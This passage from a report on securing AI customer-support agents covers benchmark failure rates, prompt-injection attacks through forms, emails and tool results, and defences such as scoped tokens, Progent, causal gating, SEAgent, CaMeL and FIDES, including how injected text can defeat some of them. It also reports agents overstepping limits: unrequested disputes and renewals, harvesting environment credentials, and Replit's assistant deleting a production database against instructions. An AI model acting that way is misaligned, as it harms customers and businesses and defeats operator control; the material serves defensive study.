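| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |

Claude Fable 5's failures in 15% of retail runs may include errors by the simulated customer or flaws in the test, so 15% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of a retailer's customers it would mishandle. Yano and colleagues had another model classify the failures of GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that scored 81.6% in retail. Of the 63 failed runs, it attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test. By that classification, the agent was at fault in about 7% of the 342 runs.

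The researchers also found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and did not indicate which to use, so the agent could pass only by luck. But the original test also inflated scores by leaving out runs in which a model repeatedly produced an empty reply or a malformed tool call. When Yano and colleagues counted these runs as failures in the English version, the small model Qwen3.5-4B fell from 85.3% to 50.9% in retail. A business that chose a cheap model by its published score could greatly overestimate how well it works.

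Mistakes that change a record do the most damage to a task. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with mistakes in steps that only read data. Each additional deviation in a record-changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1, and a 96% cut would leave it succeeding about 14% of the time. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since the test fails any run that leaves the database wrong. But a retailer would also care more about a wrong refund than a clumsy search, so it most needs the error rate for record-changing steps, which a single rate for all steps doesn't show.

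Rabanser and colleagues studied which rules agents break by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks that had passed an audit for errors. A language model then checked the conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and failures to follow the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

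The models' consistency had improved less. A model that could complete a task often failed it on another run, and many models were sensitive to rewording that kept the same meaning. At the retailer, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers because one wrote "cancel my order" and the other wrote "I don't want it any more".

### The same task, four times

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, set in customer support at an invented bank. Its 97 tasks draw on 698 documents, and the average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent must find the policy before applying it, and some tools are mentioned only in the documents.

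The test measures pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all *k* trials. When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary success rate. The table compares the results for four trials with the result expected if every task had the same chance of success and the trials were independent. The two GPT results come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and the Claude result comes from Shi and colleagues, who gave the model all the documents it needed.

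| Model | One trial | All four trials | Four trials if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, at launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, documents supplied | 39.7% | 26.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.5 passed all four trials on 20.6% of tasks, about ten times the rate expected if the trials were independent. It nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others, so a customer with one of the hard requests would gain little by asking again. Yet 20.6% is also far below its single-trial pass rate of 37.4%, so many tasks succeed on one run and fail on the next. A retailer that tried each task once before launch would miss some of those failures.

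Newer models score higher, but the best still fail nearly half the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis runs the test separately, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Sierra's.

Supplying the right documents raised the best score at launch only to about 40%, so poor searching wasn't the main problem. The agents often had the right policy but misapplied it, as the retailer's agent did with its seven working days. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions, such as recommending credit cards to a customer who had asked about accounts in general. In about 5%, the agent took steps in the wrong order. For example, one customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejected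 increases while a dispute was open, but many agents followed the order of her request and filed the dispute first.

In another 4% of failures, the agent believed a customer without checking. In one case, agents had opened a dispute for a customer and seen that the bank was still reviewing it. When he said that all his disputes had been approved, many agents credited his account, and his mistake passed into the bank's records. A better identity check, of the kind missing at Instagram, would have made no difference because the agents had already seen evidence that contradicted him.

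Telephone support adds another source of error. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks with realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. A voice agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address may be unable to find the account, and then the rest of the task fails. If the retailer added a phone line, it couldn't assume that an agent would perform as well there as in chat.

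### Confidential data and honest curiosity

An agent can also disclose confidential data simply because somebody asks for it. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CRMArena-Pro*, using a Salesforce system filled with invented business records. The agent was supposed to refuse requests for another customer's phone number or order details, internal sales figures, or unpublished pricing rules.

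With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to decline them, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from zero to 34.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.4% to 24.2%. The instruction had less effect in longer conversations, where the two models refused 26.7% and 21.3% of requests, respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction becomes less prominent as a conversation goes on.

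The extra instruction often made the agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, though Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they received the full request at the start, and 35% when they had to ask the simulated customer for details. In 9 of 20 failed conversations that the researchers examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not gotten all the information it needed.

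These models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence of how often a current model would refuse, but the weakness of the remedy is more lasting. A customer who asks whether her neighbour's sofa has arrived may only be curious, and her message may contain nothing a filter would recognise as an attack. A resource-side check on who owns each order would protect the neighbour even if the agent failed to follow its instructions.

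### Actions beyond the task

In OpenAI's thought experiment about invoices, renewing the document-signing subscription falls outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. Permission to pay a supplier isn't a decision to sign a contract with it.

A spending limit can't catch a renewal invented by the agent, since it may cost less than an ordinary invoice. OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments, while letting routine invoices through. The payment system would then need to tell the two apart, for example by accepting only payments that match an existing purchase order, which an invented renewal wouldn't have.

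Sierra found similar behaviour in tests. Many models in its banking benchmark took the right actions and then added "ostensibly helpful extras" without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Opus 4.6. An unrequested dispute could block the customer's next request if the bank refuses credit increases while a dispute is open.

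An agent can also go beyond its task when it meets an obstacle. Later, the coding assistant that had exposed passwords in 10 sessions opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. It needed one token, but according to TechRadar it retrieved all the environment variables on the computer, which held further passwords and credentials.

Sometimes an agent's action fits the task but harms a system that the agent wasn't considering. Futurism relays network engineer Sayali Patil's account of an agent that restarted a server to fix a slow connection and disrupted three other services using that server. This is a second-hand anecdote, and the company is unnamed. The retailer's agent could do similar damage on a smaller scale if it merged two customer records that looked like duplicates but belonged to a father and son with the same name.

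The most serious accidental damage comes from agents with access to live systems. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2025 press reports that an AI assistant from Replit, a maker of software development tools, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A production database is the one a business is using, so losing it can affect every customer at once. They also mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from its user.

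Replit's assistant had instructions not to delete the data, but it had the access to do so. A read-only credential for the production database would have prevented the deletion even if the assistant had ignored every instruction. However, someone else would then have had to make any legitimate changes.

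## Narrowing what the agent is permitted to do

A business can limit the harm from injected instructions and misread policies, even ones it didn't predict, by narrowing the agent's permissions. It can do this at four levels: which tools the agent can see, which arguments (the inputs to a tool, such as an order number) it may pass, which records its access token can reach, and how long the token lasts. The table applies these levels to the furniture retailer's £85 refund for order 48213.

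| Level | Broad permission | Permission for this refund | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every connected tool | Order lookup and refund | The harness |
| Arguments | Any order, any amount | Order 48213, up to £85 | A check between the model and the tools, and again the payment system |
| Records | Every customer's orders | This customer's orders | The order system |
| Time | Until someone revokes the token | Five minutes | The service that issues the token and the system that accepts it |

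Hiding the email tool stops an injected instruction from getting the agent to use it, as long as the harness also rejects calls to tools that aren't on the current list. Hiding the tool does nothing against a thief with a copied token, although the limits on records and time still apply. A business that only shortens the agent's list of tools therefore remains exposed to a breach like Drift's.

With the narrow permissions, the agent can receive chat messages, read orders, reply in the chat and make a refund. By the earlier formula, that leaves one disclosure route and one alteration route, down from 48 in total. The remaining alteration route pays out money, so the limits on order and amount matter more than one would expect from the count.

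### One refund, from login to expiry

The customer logs in to the retailer's website and reports in the chat that her order hasn't arrived. The login system has established who she is, so the name she types isn't used to identify her. A service the retailer controls then creates a task token, which OpenAI describes as bound to the agent's runtime and to the user or system that started the task. The token records the task's purpose, here one customer's missing delivery. It can't be used to open records or make payments, but the harness can exchange it for credentials that can.

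This trade is called token exchange. RFC 8693 defines it as an extension to OAuth, the family of standards behind the agent's access tokens. The harness first exchanges the task token for an access token that only the order system accepts and that covers only this customer's orders. The agent then looks up order 48213 and gets its price and delivery status.

To pay the refund, the harness needs another token, valid only at the payment system. Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services, describes a similar refund in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). In that example, before the token is issued, a policy check determines whether the amount is within the agent's limit, whether the customer is under fraud review, and whether the agent has the right relationship to the order. Restricting each token to one service also limits the damage from a leak, since the payment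 system would reject a token stolen from the courier.

The payment system then confirms for itself that the order belongs to the customer named in the token, that £85 is no more than the price, and that nobody has already refunded the order. It pays the refund, and the token expires a few minutes later. Expiry matters because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, as OpenAI points out.

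The harness attaches these tokens to the model's calls, so they never need to appear in the model's context. An injected instruction to reveal the agent's credentials would then fail, because the model wouldn't have them.

Auth0's sample code shows how an argument limit works. The business stores a $50 limit for the agent, and the authorisation system refuses when the agent attempts a $75 refund. The stored limit takes precedence over any limit sent with the request, so a manipulated request can't raise it. However, the sample records each order's owner but doesn't use that information to decide who may get a refund. It relies on someone having checked the customer before granting the agent permission for that order. If a business copied the code and granted permission for all its orders in advance, the agent could issue refunds up to the limit on any order without a check on the customer.

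### Whose authority the agent uses

The retailer's original token, which covers every customer's orders, belongs to a shared service account. This arrangement is the easiest to set up because the internal systems only have to recognise one caller. Auth0 describes a support agent that can write to the whole billing system because no narrower permission exists. The agent's job is to make small goodwill refunds, but its permissions also let it grant a customer's request for a full refund on a $10,000 order. If several agents share the account's secret, the business also can't easily tell which one acted, or cut off one without the others.

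Alternatively, the agent can act with the rights of the person using it. A customer could then see only her own orders, even if the agent tried to retrieve a neighbour's. But a person's full rights are usually much broader than one task requires. The administrator in Costello's ServiceNow test could read restricted tickets, so the agents working for her could copy one for an outsider. Auth0 observes that people use their rights selectively, whereas an agent that inherits them has all of them during every action. Even an ordinary customer may be able to change her email address, add a delivery address and close her account. An instruction hidden in an attachment could make the agent use any of those rights while it was handling her refund.

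The customer's rights are also too narrow, because she isn't allowed to issue herself a refund. An agent limited to them could look up her order but not issue the refund she came for.

A separate agent identity with delegated authority avoids both problems. The token names the customer and the agent, and each system applies rules about both. The payment system might allow the agent to make refunds of up to £100, but only on orders belonging to the customer it is serving. The agent can read only the records that the customer may see and that its own role permits. The logs show who asked for the refund and which agent made it.

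This arrangement has drawbacks. Every internal system has to support the new tokens, and the agent can do nothing when the service that issues them is down. That service also becomes a valuable target. Auth0's product keeps long-lived refresh tokens away from the agent by storing them in a central vault, but a thief who broke into such a vault might get tokens like those the hackers took from Drift.

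### Customers with no account in the internal system

Most of the retailer's customers can log in to its website but have no account in its order or payment systems, which the company built for staff. They don't need one, because the internal system can treat the agent as the caller and the customer's identity as a detail of the request. Auth0 gives the rule that an agent can refund an order only if the order belongs to a customer who has an active support ticket with that agent.

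The rule is only as reliable as the link between the ticket and the customer. The website's login system, not the agent, should create that link and sign it so that the agent can't alter it.

Someone who bought as a guest has no login either. The retailer could send a code to the email address on the order and then issue a task token for that order alone. The token shouldn't open other orders with the same surname or delivery address. If the customer can't receive the code, the agent can still answer general questions, but it should get no token for the order.

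### Published guidance and its status

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The term means that an agent can do more than its task needs. In its guide, OpenAI groups excessive agency with tool misuse and describes how approved capabilities can combine to produce an unintended business effect. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents. These lists are advice, not technical standards, and businesses have no legal duty to follow them.

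Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on organising permissions recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. The identity should stay the same, but any extra permissions should expire when the workflow ends. Roles should cover small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and read access should be separate from write access. Microsoft also recommends that downstream systems check the agent's role and scope on every call, because any integration that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system's security.

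Microsoft describes how permissions grow in practice. A team gives an agent a broad read role because that is quick, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role. The retailer's agent that could only look up parcels might get access to refunds in the same way. Microsoft advises businesses to review permissions regularly, separately and in combination, and to remove broad roles before expanding deployments to consumers. Microsoft sells identity software, and it gives no figures on how many attacks or mistakes these measures prevent.

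The IETF is working on a more technical document. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, to agents. The July version (IETF, 2026) defines no new protocol and is meant to identify gaps for later standards to fill. OpenAI's August guide listed the document as an individual draft, but by 9 September an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. That draft isn't a standard, so the retailer can't yet claim to comply with an IETF standard for agents, but it can already use the standards that the draft builds on.

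The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, it sought public comments through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, which NIST published in May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report widespread agreement among commenters that basic security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. They also wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. The analysis summarises commenters' views and sets no requirements. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI's guide cites among the efforts to extend existing security frameworks to agents.

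### Progent: permissions that shrink automatically

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of narrower permissions using a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that an email address must match. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal. By default, the program returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

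For the retailer, one rule could allow a refund if the order is 48213 and the amount is at most £100, and another could forbid any refund over £100. When the agent requests a refund, Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. A refund on order 51790 would therefore fail because no rule allows it. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

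A language model writes the policy, however. It drafts the first version from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, the model first checks whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If it may, the model reads the result and proposes a new version. For example, if the result shows that the order cost £85, the model could lower the refund limit from £100 to £85.

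The danger is that a hostile result could persuade the model to add permissions. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Unless an update is approved, the new policy must not allow any call that the old one would have blocked. An update that removed ten permissions and added one would therefore need approval.

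Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in banking, Slack, travel and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the protected agent completed about as many tasks as the unprotected one.

In these tests, the software approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies, not what the guarantee about shrinking permissions achieves. A first policy that never changed already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this required far fewer decisions than reviewing every update.

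*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results may loosen those policies during an update. The solver check answers the second objection if expansions need approval, but not if that approval is automatic. The solver also can't determine whether the first policy was sensible, since it only compares one policy with another.

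A larger problem for customer support is that Progent assumes the user is honest and builds the first policy from her request. That is reasonable for an employee's personal assistant, but the retailer's user is a customer who might ask for a refund on someone else's order. Progent's generic policies suit this case better. The business writes these rules by hand, and they stay fixed during every task and override whatever the model writes. The retailer could use them to forbid refunds on orders that don't belong to the logged-in customer, provided the customer's identity comes from the login system.

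### Causal gating: hiding a tool until someone authorises it

Progent's rules block a forbidden call after the agent has attempted it. Iyer and Babu's risk-aware causal gating, published in June 2026, keeps a risky tool off the agent's list until the tool is both necessary and authorised.

Each tool's description lists the facts it needs before it can run and the facts it produces. The refund tool might need an order number and produce a completed refund. Risky tools also need an authorisation fact, such as "the customer owns this order". At each step, the software finds a sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tools in that sequence. If the next tool is risky and its authorisation is missing, the software hides it and instead shows a trusted tool that can obtain the authorisation. If there is no such tool, the software stops and requests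 outside help.

When several sequences would work, the software chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A high-risk tool has a risk value of 4, and λ sets how strongly the business wants to avoid risk. Lower scores are better. With λ at 0.5, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is better than the score of a safe sequence of four steps. With λ at 2, the same step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the safe sequence has the better score.

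Iyer and Babu built their own benchmark, with 100 tools and 182 tasks. Its main agent was a simple program, not a language model, and it followed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. An earlier method that showed only the tools needed next, without considering risk, reduced attack success to 25%, and gating with λ at 2 reduced it to zero. All three setups completed every task. With λ at 0.5, attacks still failed, but so did half the tasks that needed authorisation, because the software chose a risky shortcut and then hid the tool for it. Overall task success fell to 89%.

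The drop to zero follows almost directly from the design, because even an obedient agent can't call a tool that the harness won't run. Seven real language models gave the same results, each falling from 25% to zero. This uniformity reflects the benchmark more than the models. The 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 test tasks that had a risky shortcut, and the harness forced the model to choose a tool where possible, which may have left it little opportunity to refuse.

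In the more useful test, the researchers broke the method's main assumption by letting injected text write the authorisation fact itself, and attack success rose back to 25%. At the retailer, the fact "the customer owns this order" therefore has to come from the order and login systems. If the agent could record it after reading an email that said so, anyone could pass the gate by sending such an email.

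Some authorisations in the benchmark are weak for this reason. For instance, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, although the delete tool appears only if the task requires a deletion. A business would probably want clearer evidence before allowing an irreversible action.

### Mandatory access control: rules about what came before

Both methods check whether a tool fits the current task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which also checks what the agent used earlier. It applies mandatory access control, in which central rules govern every program and no program can exempt itself.

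In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy and private. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a forbidden path, starting with the most specific rule. The first rule that matches can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent would block it. Progent is therefore safer when a business forgets a rule, but it will cause more complaints because it also blocks ordinary tasks that the business forgot to allow.

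One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change after the agent has read unverified material from an external tool. This is a simple form of information-flow tracking, which follows untrusted text through the system.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured task success on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, which has 52 tools. There, the full system with its memory component averaged 68.29% correct, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. They call the average difference modest, but the score fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools. It rose slightly on simpler tasks and more on longer ones.

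In a version of API-Bank without the memory component, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent this. Since anyone can edit Wikipedia, that label would also let an attacker's text through.

The retailer would face this problem every day. A customer who emails a PDF about a broken table leg wants the agent to read it and then pay a refund, but the rule forbids paying a refund after reading the PDF. The retailer could change the rule to require an employee's approval instead, but the very low rate of wrong refusals on API-Bank still wouldn't carry over to a support inbox.

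The table brings together the main results of the three methods.

| Method and test | Attacks before | Attacks after | Tasks before | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | – | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | – | About the same |
| Causal gating, compared with all tools visible | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Causal gating, compared with the earlier filter | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
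| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | – | – |
| SEAgent, API-Bank with memory | – | – | 72.97% | 68.29% |

The AgentDojo results don't show that SEAgent is better than Progent. SEAgent's score of zero might come partly from blocking legitimate work, and we can't determine that from task success on API-Bank. None of these benchmarks includes a customer who lies about their own order.

### Requests that change halfway through

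A customer may start by asking where her parcel is, learn that it is lost and then want a refund. The retailer can't write a complete policy for this conversation before it starts, but it can let the agent's permissions change with the task.

The agent would start with read access to her orders and get a refund token only when it needed one. This helps only if the service that issues the token checks facts the model didn't supply, such as the customer's login and the courier's delivery record. If the service issues a token whenever the model requests one, an injected instruction can make the model request it. Causal gating failed in the same way when outside text could create its own authorisation.

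Letting a language model write the policy makes it easier to cover unusual requests, but the model can get the policy wrong. Progent's results varied with the model that wrote its policies, though attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model tested. The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubted that even a person could have distinguished them without knowing which tools to trust. When the researchers used that knowledge to write rules by hand, attack success fell to zero.

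A retailer's support agent needs model-written policies less than a general-purpose assistant does. Most support requests fall into a few types, such as tracking, returns and address changes, so employees can write and test one policy for each. People make mistakes in policies too, as Auth0's sample code shows. A useful test includes both calls that should work and calls that should fail, such as a refund on another customer's order.

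OpenAI warns that controls strict enough to obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. At the retailer, an employee tired of correcting failed refunds might give the agent a token with broad permissions as a temporary fix, but Microsoft notes that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent.

### Harm within the permitted limits

An agent with exactly the permissions it should have may still pay a customer who falsely claims that her table never arrived. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as a seller tricking an agent into preferring his product among several valid options. Iyer and Babu likewise exclude the misuse of a tool after someone has properly authorised it.

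Narrow permissions still limit how much the retailer can lose to the lie. The customer can get £85 for her own order, but she can't get £850 or a refund on someone else's order. To avoid paying the false claim at all, the retailer needs evidence about the delivery, such as the courier's photograph or a signature. It also needs a limit on repeated claims.

Progent also doesn't cover harm in the agent's text replies, because it checks only tool calls. The retailer would still need the limit on records to keep a neighbour's address out of the chat.

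## Keeping untrusted text away from consequential actions

Every permission the furniture retailer's agent holds may be justified. It reads customer records to answer questions, reads the courier's notes to trace parcels, and sends email to people who don't use the chat. But text in a driver's note could still cause it to email a customer's details to a stranger. As OpenAI observes, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The retailer can keep these permissions and control which text can influence how the agent uses them.

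Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that an agent able to do any task can meet this standard with current language models. A retailer's support agent has a better chance, because the retailer knows roughly what customers will ask for.

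### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline from 31 October, is the simplest version of this idea. It extends the lethal trifecta from data theft to harmful changes, and lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

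Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context, the agent needs supervision by a person or through another reliable check.

The retailer's agent has all three because it needs A to read customers' messages, B to look up orders, and C to pay refunds. Meta's closest example is a public-facing travel assistant that keeps A and B and restricts C. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant visits only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has composed. A traveller can approve spending her own money, but an employee or the payment system would have to approve the retailer's refunds.

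The travel assistant also answers questions, and Meta evidently doesn't count these answers as external communication. That is reasonable if the only private data the assistant can access belongs to the person asking. The retailer can treat its chat replies the same way only if the agent can't read other customers' records during the session.

An agent may swap one property for another partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits research better than customer support, where the agent has to reply after reading the customer's order.

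In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) reports Meta's answer to his objection that A and C can cause harm without B. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, said that B covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B could therefore make only changes that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also relabelled the overlaps in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

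Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule's limit of two properties less useful. A payment system is a sensitive system, so a refund tool gives an agent both B and C. An agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds therefore breaks the rule even if it never opens a customer record. For changes that matter, the rule then means that an agent shouldn't combine them with untrusted input unless something else checks the result. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available. Meta cautions that it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in a reply.

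### One model plans and another reads

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so one suspicious email restricts what the agent may do for the rest of it. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more selective because it splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the instructions, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A conventional program, the orchestrator, passes material between them.

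Suppose a sales employee asks the agent to send a quote to the hotel that enquired about forty chairs through the web form:

1. The privileged model requests the enquiry. The orchestrator stores the text as a variable called ENQUIRY and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the number of chairs and the contact's email address. The quarantined model reads the enquiry, and the orchestrator stores its answers as QUANTITY and ADDRESS.
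3. The privileged model calls the pricing tool with QUANTITY and the email tool with ADDRESS. The orchestrator inserts the actual values as it makes each call.

The only model that reads the enquiry can't look anything up, so it can't follow an instruction in the enquiry to look up other customers. In the attacks on Salesforce's forms, by contrast, the agent that read the stranger's text could also retrieve other people's records.

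The stranger can still influence the values. The enquiry might cause the quarantined model to return 4,000 chairs, or an address unrelated to the hotel. The danger grows if that model also receives private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an email assistant in which a quarantined model drafting a reply could use non-printing characters to hide confidential information in it. So the retailer should not give the quarantined model other customers' records along with the hotel's enquiry.

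### CaMeL: a fixed plan and values with a known origin

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on the values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, the privileged model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and these records.

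Suppose the employee also wants the quote to mention the hotel's previous orders. The order history comes from the customer database, and only the retailer's staff and the hotel's registered contact are permitted to read it. If the enquiry gives a different address, the policy can block the history from being sent there. It might still allow a plain price quote, since there is little harm in a stranger learning the price of forty chairs.

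*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts checking the origin of each value with sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Origin checks can distinguish that message from a legitimate one even when both use the same email tool.

The fixed plan also limits legitimate work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that tools return later. An employee could ask the agent to summarize a supplier's email, but not to carry out whatever requests it contains. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent and SEAgent, they put the loss of completed tasks at up to 30%, a figure that covers both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES. In return, any tool call that violates the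 policy is blocked, although this prevents injection only when the policies and the records of where data came from are correct.

Python also makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points to features such as dynamic typing, which lets a variable hold different kinds of values as the program runs. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. Such a rule could require an ownership check before any refund, or a confirmation afterward.

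A retailer can't easily buy any of this yet. In his 2026 guide, McKerchar found no production-grade version of CaMeL, and no mainstream agent software that used it or the dual-model pattern. His examples were mostly coding tools, so he may have missed a specialised support product.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES comes from Microsoft, where Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted an established security technique to agents. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from that data. FIDES uses one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality (the set of people who may read the data). When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

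- it is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is untrusted
- readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Helen Marsh and the staff may read her order, and the courier and the staff may read a delivery report, only the staff may read a message that draws on both. The agent then couldn't tell Helen where her parcel is. To avoid this, the retailer would have to list each customer as a permitted reader of reports about her deliveries, and similarly decide who may read the rest of its data.

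The planning model in FIDES starts with a trusted context. If a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES hides that part in a variable and leaves trusted parts, such as an order date, visible. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted. This gives the planning model a choice that CaMeL doesn't offer, but with a penalty, because two policies check every tool call that follows:

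- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision came from a trusted context.
- The agent may send data only to recipients who are all permitted to read it.

FIDES can relax the first policy when the planning model needs only a small amount of information. It might query the quarantined model on whether the courier's note mentions a neighbour, and accept only yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, which is too little to convey an instruction. The answer can still be false, since the driver may have lied about leaving the table next door.

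### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. The table shows successful attacks and the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged from the attack results.

| Design | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
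|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Hidden variables only | No | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

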